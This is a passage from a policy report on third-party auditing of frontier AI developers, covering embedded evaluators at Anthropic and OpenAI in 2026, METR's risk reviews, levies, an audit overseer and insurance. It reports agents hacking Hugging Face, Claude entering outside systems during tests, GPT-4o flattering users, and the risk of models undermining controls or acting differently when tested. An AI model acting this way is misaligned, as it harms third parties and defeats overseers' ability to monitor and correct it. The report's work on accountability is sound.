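The restrictions also have a legitimate purpose. A company reading its logs cannot easily tell a researcher who asks for weapon instructions from a person who wants the weapon. If it exempted anyone who claimed to be doing research, criminals would make the same claim. But a blanket ban affects independent examiners most, because a commissioned auditor has a contract that permits the test, while an academic or journalist may have only the terms that every customer accepts.

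*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group of co-authors, examines what happens after an outsider finds a flaw. Software companies have long had routines for receiving reports of security bugs, but AI developers often lack an equivalent for other flaws, such as dangerous advice. Without one, researchers may tell one company privately, publish the flaw at once or say nothing. The same flaw often affects several companies' models, so a private report to one company can leave the others' users exposed. Both papers recommend legal protection for good-faith testers.

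### What auditors say blocks their work

Auditors describe different obstacles from those in the trade groups' comments. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini identified 438 people and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic auditing or closely related work. They surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Only 1% of respondents thought existing regulation was sufficient. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recommends compulsory audits against clear standards, publication of the main findings, and accreditation for auditors.

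The respondents were not neutral, since a mandate would bring many of them work. But they also called for accreditation, which would expose them to scrutiny too, and a purely self-interested group might not have asked for that. They answered before ChatGPT existed, when most of the field dealt with narrower systems such as hiring software and face recognition.

For a later study, *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Victor Ojewale and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and catalogued several hundred audit tools. Many of the tools help set standards or measure a system's performance, but far fewer help people discover harm or act on the results. Better software for running tests would therefore solve only part of the problem. Groves and colleagues found that auditors under New York's hiring law also had trouble getting data.

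These accounts are compatible with the objection that auditing is immature, but the surveys suggest that waiting for the field to mature would remove only some of the obstacles. Training more people will ease the shortage of auditors, but companies could still withhold data or ban testers for as long as the law allows.

### Commercial reasons to accept an audit

Companies do buy audits when their customers insist. Protofect told NTIA that companies have few incentives to commission one unless the law, clients or partners require it. Corporate software buyers already often ask suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the supplier's controls over security and related matters, and a supplier without one can lose the contract.

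AI Tool Briefing's *Great American AI Act*, an unsigned blog post for business buyers, predicts something similar for AI. A bank that wants to use a frontier model cannot easily find out whether the developer keeps its safety promises, but it could learn this from a licensed auditor's report. The source is minor, and its reasoning is sound but incomplete. Such buyers would mainly want to know about risks to themselves, so an auditor might satisfy the bank without ever examining how the same model treats a lonely teenager.

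Investors have a similar interest, because a hidden fault can become a lawsuit or a cancelled contract. Evidence that they demand AI audits is harder to find. Protofect's comment mentions clients and partners but not shareholders. A shareholder who expects a quick launch to raise the share price may prefer to avoid the delay of an audit.

A large developer may also accept an audit mandate because it would bind rivals too and could come with simpler rules. Trahan promised that the FRONTIER Act would give companies "a single, clear national standard", and a company that faces separate duties in California, New York and Illinois could save more on legal work than it spends on the auditor.

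Critics also argue that big companies support regulation because smaller rivals cannot afford it. The audit clauses give this theory little support, because those rivals would not need an audit. Illinois exempts any developer with revenue of $500 million or less, and the FRONTIER Act exempts those that have spent less than $1 billion on AI.

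## Case reports: outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies in the second half of 2026, although no law yet required them to. Until then, most outside evaluators had seen only a nearly finished model, for a few weeks at best. The new programmes give evaluators access to parts of the training process and some internal records, and some let them talk to staff. The companies and the evaluators have both published terms, so the public can see which decisions each company kept for itself.

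### From release tests to internal models

OpenAI has supported outside testing of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. For GPT-5, it arranged assessments of the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments and carry out cyberattacks.

The nonprofit METR did some of these evaluations. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026, 12 of them done in partnership with the developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. METR had the developer's cooperation for every closed model on the list.

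METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a one-month pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot examined the risk of misalignment, meaning behaviour that goes against the developer's intentions, in AI agents used inside the four companies. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to their unedited written reasoning. The pilot assessed the risk only at one point in time, and an incident that summer strengthened the case for having outside evaluators stay longer.

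### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. METR briefly and independently investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. METR's president, Chris Painter, then told a US Senate subcommittee that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what people had observed AI systems doing (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

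Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo gives three general reasons to look earlier and more widely. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. And models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

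The point about timing is hard to dispute, because the incident happened in July, before the model was finished, so testing the finished model could not have prevented it. But embedded evaluators might not have prevented it either, since OpenAI's own staff had full access and failed to do so. Apollo also wanted the access it was recommending, and seven weeks later it announced that it had a place in OpenAI's programme.

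Anthropic's experience that summer is some evidence that outside scrutiny can help even before the outsiders have looked at anything. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling material to share with METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Those transcripts contained a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

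Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before, and found no further cases of similar or worse severity. Its own staff found the missing records because METR was about to read them, though they might have found them later without METR.

### The promises of September

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give embedded evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would verify that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei pointed to the supervisors who work alongside employees at some banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan whatever its rivals did. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same kind of access. Both companies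 then signed the White House accord.

The comparison with banks makes the plan look better than it is. A bank supervisor has legal powers, but as Gyges points out, Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has there.

The first partner Anthropic announced, on 18 September, was the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will look for weaknesses by attacking models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic's share would average $200 million a year, enough for about 200 audits at the $1 million that Brundage and colleagues gave as a starting price for their second assurance level. But the money is for building up the field, and we can't tell from it how much Accenture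 will earn from evaluating Anthropic.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members, who use company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that it cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

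OpenAI took longer to prepare its own programme. In September it published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Brundage and colleagues would also allow fixes before publication. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

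### Six sets of terms

The table compares the arrangements, mainly using the parties' own announcements.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Staff and time | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Investment planned over five years | No agreed standard for reporting yet |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including faster AI research | Six people; the first deep assessment took 11 weeks | Its conclusions, with redactions by Anthropic |
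| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' controls | Six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions by OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; later, its monitoring | Two assessments planned | Findings, with redactions by OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December | Results on released models only, with redactions |
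| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | A continuing collaboration | Some findings; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

METR's access to the largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) includes checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and records of the model's actions and suspected misalignment. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out procedures for all four assessors, such as conflict-of-interest disclosures, cooling-off periods and a way to resolve disputes.

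The Goodfire arrangement is the least like an audit, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If the report is right, Goodfire is in an awkward position as an evaluator of OpenAI, whatever the quality of its research.

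The agreement limits how Apollo can use what OpenAI staff say in conversation. If an engineer mentions that a team skipped a safety test, for example, Apollo must either establish the fact independently or get a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it, called an attestation, before publishing it. If OpenAI declines to give one, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company a say over evidence that might embarrass it.

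Transluce has a different restriction. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. If they find that OpenAI's tests miss deception in that model, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will see the finding in the full report, but the public will learn of it only if a released model has the same problem. OpenAI must also approve each Transluce employee in advance, and it decides on requests for further access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

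The right to describe such limits recurs in several of the agreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it "meta-transparency" and an essential part of the pilot. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but it can't do so just because a finding is unfavourable. Readers of Apollo's reports should at least be able to tell where the gaps are. This is an improvement on the HireVue audit, whose readers had to sign a nondisclosure agreement.

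### Evaluators who take no fee

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, although companies give it free access to their models. Transluce is also working unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Both therefore avoid the most obvious form of the auditee-pays model, a fee from the company being audited.

Outside evaluators still have a reason to keep a company's goodwill, because they need access to its next models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An organisation that studies the most advanced AI can easily avoid holding equity, but operational independence is harder because only a few companies can supply those systems.

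Gyges also criticises METR's dependence on AI companies through personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would fail the independence rules for financial auditors. The concern is reasonable, given the bias that Moore and colleagues measured among accountants. METR's disclosure helps readers judge its work but does not remove the ties.

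Accenture has few such friendships, as far as anyone has reported, but it makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, and a damaging report on a leading model could make some of them hesitate. Anthropic sees this experience as an advantage because Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice, and it can be one even though Accenture also has a commercial interest.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes. Embedded evaluations are hard to repeat because a second evaluator would need the same place inside the company, records and permissions to check the first one's results.

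### "Employee-like" access at OpenAI

Critics found OpenAI's November terms much narrower than Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, who she said "tell you what you're missing." Apollo can speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where an evaluator might learn what worries the staff.

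OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Standards are lacking, as Anthropic had also said in September. But that is a weak defence of these particular limits, because Altman promised employee-like access and OpenAI knows what its employees can see. Transluce, which has an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, wrote that its access "is not comparable to" that of an employee.

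Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but he concluded that the programme did not meet the commitment Altman made on 12 September. OpenAI did not mention that commitment and presented the programme as a way of keeping its White House promises, which Mowshowitz thought plausible. Those promises are worded so loosely that a company can keep them while falling well short of what its chief executive pledged.

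There are reasonable arguments for some limits. A company's message archive contains personal matters and trade secrets unrelated to safety, and each extra account with access to unreleased models is another that a thief could use. Anthropic also set limits. METR did not have unrestricted access to its internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But METR interviewed about 15 of Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic's announcement describes the access as employee-like, a term Transluce expressly rejects for its own access.

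The OpenAI pilots are also short. GovAI's recommendations for embedded assessment include continuous work and a public report at least every quarter. Transluce has six weeks, with a more complete assessment to follow in early 2027. Apollo has more time and more staff, with six people working over four months. If all six work full time, they will do about four times as much work as METR did in its 11-week assessment of Anthropic, which took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff.

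### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October, between Altman's promise and the November agreements, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides of the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI said the three committed a "breach of trust". It said that an investigation had found they broke company policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

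The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to Korbak, the company objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and Korbak replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. They also worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. When the November terms came out, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

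The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share information that company policy forbids sharing, and a company can enforce that policy more strictly when the disclosure is embarrassing. Determining whether either happened here would require reading the messages and comparing the case with how OpenAI treated similar breaches. Both sides have an interest in how the public sees the case, so neither account is enough to show that OpenAI punished anyone for cooperating with METR.

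Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could affect the pilots, because employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with an evaluator may be less willing to talk to the next one. Clear written rules on what staff can tell an assessor would help. OpenAI's November procedures include rules on employee discussions, but employees still need to know whether the assessor can hear a concern without first involving the company.

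### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published several opinions in 2026 on Anthropic's assessments of its own risks. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. A survey of how staff used the model had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone, but other evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it.

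Anthropic published its next risk report in August. By then it had raised its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on eight claims. They include claims about ability (its models are unlikely to be good at doing harm unnoticed), motives (severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely) and safeguards (the company would have some chance of limiting the damage).

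Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion of this argument on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version of the report, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

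METR's reason for agreeing also matters, because it affects how long the finding will remain valid. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the finding may not apply to a more capable model. A finding based on strong safeguards could last longer if the company maintained them. METR's opinion is therefore a reason to repeat the assessment soon.

This review was relatively light because Jurkovic and colleagues read only Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not have the deeper access announced five days earlier. They also worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic allowed the critical review to be published without redactions, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's feedback.

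One published review cannot show how often companies veto reviews, because a vetoed review might leave no public trace. New York's missing bias audits pose a similar problem. Anthropic removed the veto from its later agreement with METR, which is therefore valuable even if the company would never have used that power.

### The November assessment of AI research

METR's more ambitious study, published on 5 November, was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI development. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing employee surveys and internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

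METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

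The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 that combined score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

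METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and saw no obvious bottleneck to a further one over the next year. In response, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put AI capable of fully improving itself less than a year away, but accepted that the estimates could be wrong. In its coverage of the findings, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, which is a broader claim than a finding about well-specified tasks.

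The study also let outsiders compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a less certain private version. In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

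The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left readers with a firmer impression than Anthropic's own researchers had. Only someone with both versions could have pointed this out.

METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and had updated it since its previous risk report.

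### When the best evidence stays private

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about research speed. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

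Anthropic's reason is plausible, because the study was about how a leading laboratory speeds up its research, and those details are valuable to rivals. Ding's model of safety warnings, in which a laboratory withholds evidence for fear of spurring on its competitors, fits the case well. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason, and readers cannot tell the difference without seeing the material.

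METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both uncertain how to combine it. The evidence was therefore not decisive, but other experts might have weighed it differently if they had been able to see it. Readers who want to check the factor of two can use the benchmark analysis, which gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9, but they must rely on METR's judgment for much of the rest.

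A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's judgement without making any secrets public. Anthropic already works with several evaluators, so it could arrange this.

### Models in training and products in use

OpenAI says that its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. The company's staff already use these models, and the Hugging Face incident showed that outsiders can be harmed before any customer has access. But the pilots are not designed to find the faults that users of ChatGPT and Claude noticed in 2025. In April 2025, an evaluator working under Apollo's present terms would have been looking for signs that a model was undermining its controls, and could easily have missed that GPT-4o had started to flatter people.

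In its August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that detect misuse, that had gone unnoticed for 11 months. According to ai.rud.is, the gap led Anthropic to revise its earlier assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. By the delay formula for continuous audits, quarterly checks that each had an even chance of detecting such a gap would have found it after four and a half months on average. METR's research assessment and its misalignment review covered other subjects.

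Accenture's work comes closest to an ongoing third-party audit of deployed AI systems, because it includes testing safeguards and draws on experience of how businesses use AI. It also has the largest budget and the least settled rules for what evaluators may see and report.

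## Proposals to change the incentives

Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it. When Anthropic announced the partnership in September 2026, it said there was "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, the company thinks the money should come from a pool or from government, and says it is paying directly because neither source exists yet. It was easy for Anthropic to say this, since nobody was asking it to pay into a pool. Still, a leading developer has publicly accepted the main criticism of the auditee-pays model.

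Some proposals would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Others would give companies more to gain from an honest audit, or protect people who look for faults without the companies' permission.

### Who pays, and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay auditors. An industry levy would take a small share of every developer's revenue for a common fund, which would hire the auditors and receive their reports. A regulator could instead charge each company a set fee for its own audit and pass the money on through a central pool, which is how auditors were paid in the Gujarat trial. An insurer could pay for an audit before deciding whether to cover a company and at what price.

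Paying auditors from a new source does little if the company can still replace them. In the auditor's decision condition, honesty costs the auditor its future fees multiplied by s, the chance of losing the client. If a regulator pays but the company picks the auditor each year, s stays the same. If a third party assigns the auditor, s falls close to zero. The Gujarat trial supports combining independent payment with third-party assignment, though only alongside backchecks and pay for accuracy.

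A lottery could send auditors with the wrong expertise to a frontier developer, so the assigning body would have to match a few specialists to a few companies, and companies would lobby to influence its choices. Arbitration services often let each side strike names from a list. If the assigning body did the same, a company could reject an auditor who also works for its closest rival, but it couldn't choose its own auditor.

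Each source of funding creates its own bias. Insurers, whom Brundage and colleagues consider natural clients for auditors, want accurate estimates of the losses they cover but have less reason to care about other losses. A government pool depends on yearly budgets, and the government may be a large customer of the audited company. If an industry body funds audits through a levy, the audited companies still collectively choose and pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommended no particular model but wanted to see progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

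### What a levy could buy

If AI developers together earned $100 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million. That is somewhat more than the £66 million a year that funds the UK's AI Security Institute and its 100 or more technical staff, and half of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in evaluation capacity per year on average. The table shows one way to spend the levy, using the rough audit prices from Brundage and colleagues.

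| Use | Calculation | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Year-round inspection of the six largest developers | 6 × $5 million | 30 |
| Second-level audits of other developers | 20 × $1 million | 20 |
| First-level audits of smaller developers | 40 × $0.5 million | 20 |
| Repeats of a fifth of this work by a second auditor | 20% of $70 million | 14 |
| Training and research on methods | | 10 |
| Administration | | 6 |

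The fund would run short of experienced auditors before money. If an experienced auditor costs $400,000 a year, the $84 million for audits and repeat audits would employ 210 people, a large share of the few hundred who now work full-time on frontier safety evaluation. In its first years, the fund might do better to spend more on training auditors and less on audits.

Whoever controls the budget could also quietly weaken the system. An industry board could spend the money on uncontroversial tests, such as checking the chat assistant's replies for spelling mistakes, and skip the repeat audits. A government agency could go easy on a company the government favours. An independent board with a majority from outside the AI and audit industries would be safer, but it would still face pressure from its largest payers. A developer with $40 billion in revenue would supply 40% of the fund. A law should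 therefore set the levy and bar companies from withholding their share after a bad report.

A levy on revenue also misses developers with nothing to sell. Safe Superintelligence, which Brundage and colleagues mention as a developer that does not prioritise releasing products, would pay almost nothing, although its internal models might need an audit. The levy itself also gives companies no reason to be careful, because careful and careless companies pay the same rate.

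For over twenty years, listed companies in the US have paid a levy that covers most of the costs of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), roughly in proportion to their market value. The levy funds the overseer, but each company still hires and pays its own auditor. The US system is therefore good evidence that a government can collect such a levy, but it provides little evidence about whether levy-funded auditors are more honest.

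### Ties that remain without a fee

An auditor can also depend on a company in other ways, such as through consulting contracts. Financial auditors already face limits on consulting for their audit clients, and Brundage and colleagues want a strict boundary between auditing and consulting in AI too. They also want to limit the share of an audit firm's income that comes from one client. In other fields, the warning level is typically 10% or 15% of the firm's yearly fees.

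An auditor that specialises in frontier AI would struggle to meet that limit. If it worked only for the six signatories of the White House accord, in equal amounts, it would get 16.7% of its income from each and exceed even the looser limit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher one. A very large firm could meet the limit easily. Accenture's revenue is about $70 billion a year, so $200 million a year from Anthropic would be only 0.3% of it. A limit on client share therefore favours large general firms over the specialists who know most about frontier models.

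Accenture has a different tie to Anthropic, because it is also a major customer. According to Stanciuc, it has the largest deployment of Claude Code. On 18 September, the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). One condition is that an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company it examines. Accenture's role at Anthropic appears not to meet this condition.

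The letter also asks for funding that will continue after an unflattering report. Several of the best-known evaluators rely on donors instead of company fees, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that this only makes their ties to the companies less direct. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust "Cleaner Futures", an imaginary evaluator of oil companies that had the same kinds of connections to the oil industry.

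The forum, a group of twelve research organisations including METR and Transluce, has an independence standard called AEF-1. It requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest and forbids payment that depends on the result. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 also does not require donors to disclose their stakes in AI companies, and it cannot stop a company from using access to its next model as leverage.

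These criticisms concern the structure, and Bak-Coleman does not show that any evaluator softened a finding. A levy would address only the criticism about donors. Addressing the one about job offers would require a cooling-off period, during which auditors may not join a company they have examined. Brundage and colleagues recommend such periods but worry that long ones would exclude too many of the few experts available. As a compromise, they would let recent company employees do narrow technical work on an audit led by someone else. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company. Securing access would require a legal right of entry, which no payment reform provides.

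### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up a PCAOB for AI, a nonprofit body that would accredit auditors, inspect their work and punish serious failures. A government would approve the body's standards, and the body could pay enough to compete for skilled staff. Auditors would have to give it access to their files. Its most useful power might be to have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, which would raise the chance of exposure (q in the auditor's decision condition). Companies could still choose and pay their auditors, so the reform would be easier to introduce than a system that assigns auditors to companies.

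The PCAOB's record is mixed but fairly encouraging. Natural experiments suggest that its inspections improved audits abroad, but its inspectors still find many bad audits at home. By the board's count, auditors had failed to gather enough evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that a staff report found further improvement in 2025 across a broad range of firms. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) describes better results in the 2026 reports on the six largest firms.

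Deficiency rates can fall because audits improve or because inspections become less strict. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* that the board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, plans to overhaul the inspection programme. This could make later rates hard to compare with earlier ones.

An overseer can also lose its independence or its powers. In 2019, the accounting firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges by the US securities regulator, partly because former PCAOB employees who had joined the firm had obtained lists of the audits the PCAOB was about to inspect. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its duties to the securities regulator, but the Senate dropped the idea. The PCAOB has since proposed loosening its own rules. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that it would scrap a requirement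 that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving several governments a say in appointing the AI overseer's board, to make political capture harder. That might protect the overseer from any one government, but the governments would have to agree on its standards.

Accreditation is a more modest reform that could start sooner. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further certificates in specialities such as biosecurity. Academic researchers could take the training and help ease the shortage of auditors. But accreditors earn fees from the auditors they approve, which creates the same conflict of interest as auditees paying their auditors. Faveri and colleagues therefore want governments to set minimum requirements that accreditors cannot lower. They cite Canada's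 privacy law, where policymakers set basic expectations for auditors' training and for what a review should cover. Even so, accreditation only establishes an auditor's competence, and an accredited auditor might still not report a fault that its client wants to hide.

### Insurance priced on audit results

If an insurer charges less to cover a well-audited system, the company has a reason to buy the audit and fix what it finds. The insurer would receive the audit report and could refuse cover or demand repairs. Managers might then see the risk of a rare future loss reflected in the premium they pay every year.

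This effect is easy to overestimate. In the earlier example, an audit of the chat assistant would have cost $6 million and reduced the company's expected liability by $5 million, so the company declined it. If the company is fully insured, the insurer receives that $5 million saving. Even if the insurer passes all of it on through a lower premium, the audit still costs the company $1 million more than it saves. If the insurer ignores audits and charges everyone the same premium, the company saves nothing by auditing and has less incentive to do so than it had without insurance.

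Insurance adds to the incentive to get audited when managers underestimate their company's risks, or when a company is too small to pay the damages it might owe and so ignores most of them. It can add more if customers require insurance and insurers require an audit, because a company without an audit would then also lose sales.

The policy must also cover the harm. If a policy pays at most $50 million, the insurer has little reason to care whether a disaster would cost $100 million or $10 billion. Premiums do not reflect harm that nobody can sue over. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mainly with the everyday risks of using AI systems, and much less with the uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

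Even that role is unsettled, as some insurers have begun to exclude AI-related harm from ordinary policies while others offer special cover. These exclusions often need government approval, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to approve them, so that companies know which risks they carry themselves. They also want frontier companies that sell to government to have insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

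### AIUC-1, a scheme already on sale

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) already combines audits with insurance. Its AIUC-1 certificate covers AI agents, such as the furniture shop's refund agent. The company that sells or runs the agent pays for the certification. Testers attack the agent, and the results help determine its insurance terms. Business customers can ask to see the certificate before they buy. According to Desai, the joint service with the accountants' body AICPA pairs the certificate with a SOC 2 examination, so buyers get a check of the seller's ordinary controls as well as the technical tests.

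AIUC-1 includes retesting every quarter, so it is closer to an ongoing audit than most certificates are. In the furniture shop example, a quarterly test in July could find the fault that appeared in May, much sooner than a yearly audit would but still about two months later than the automatic check did.

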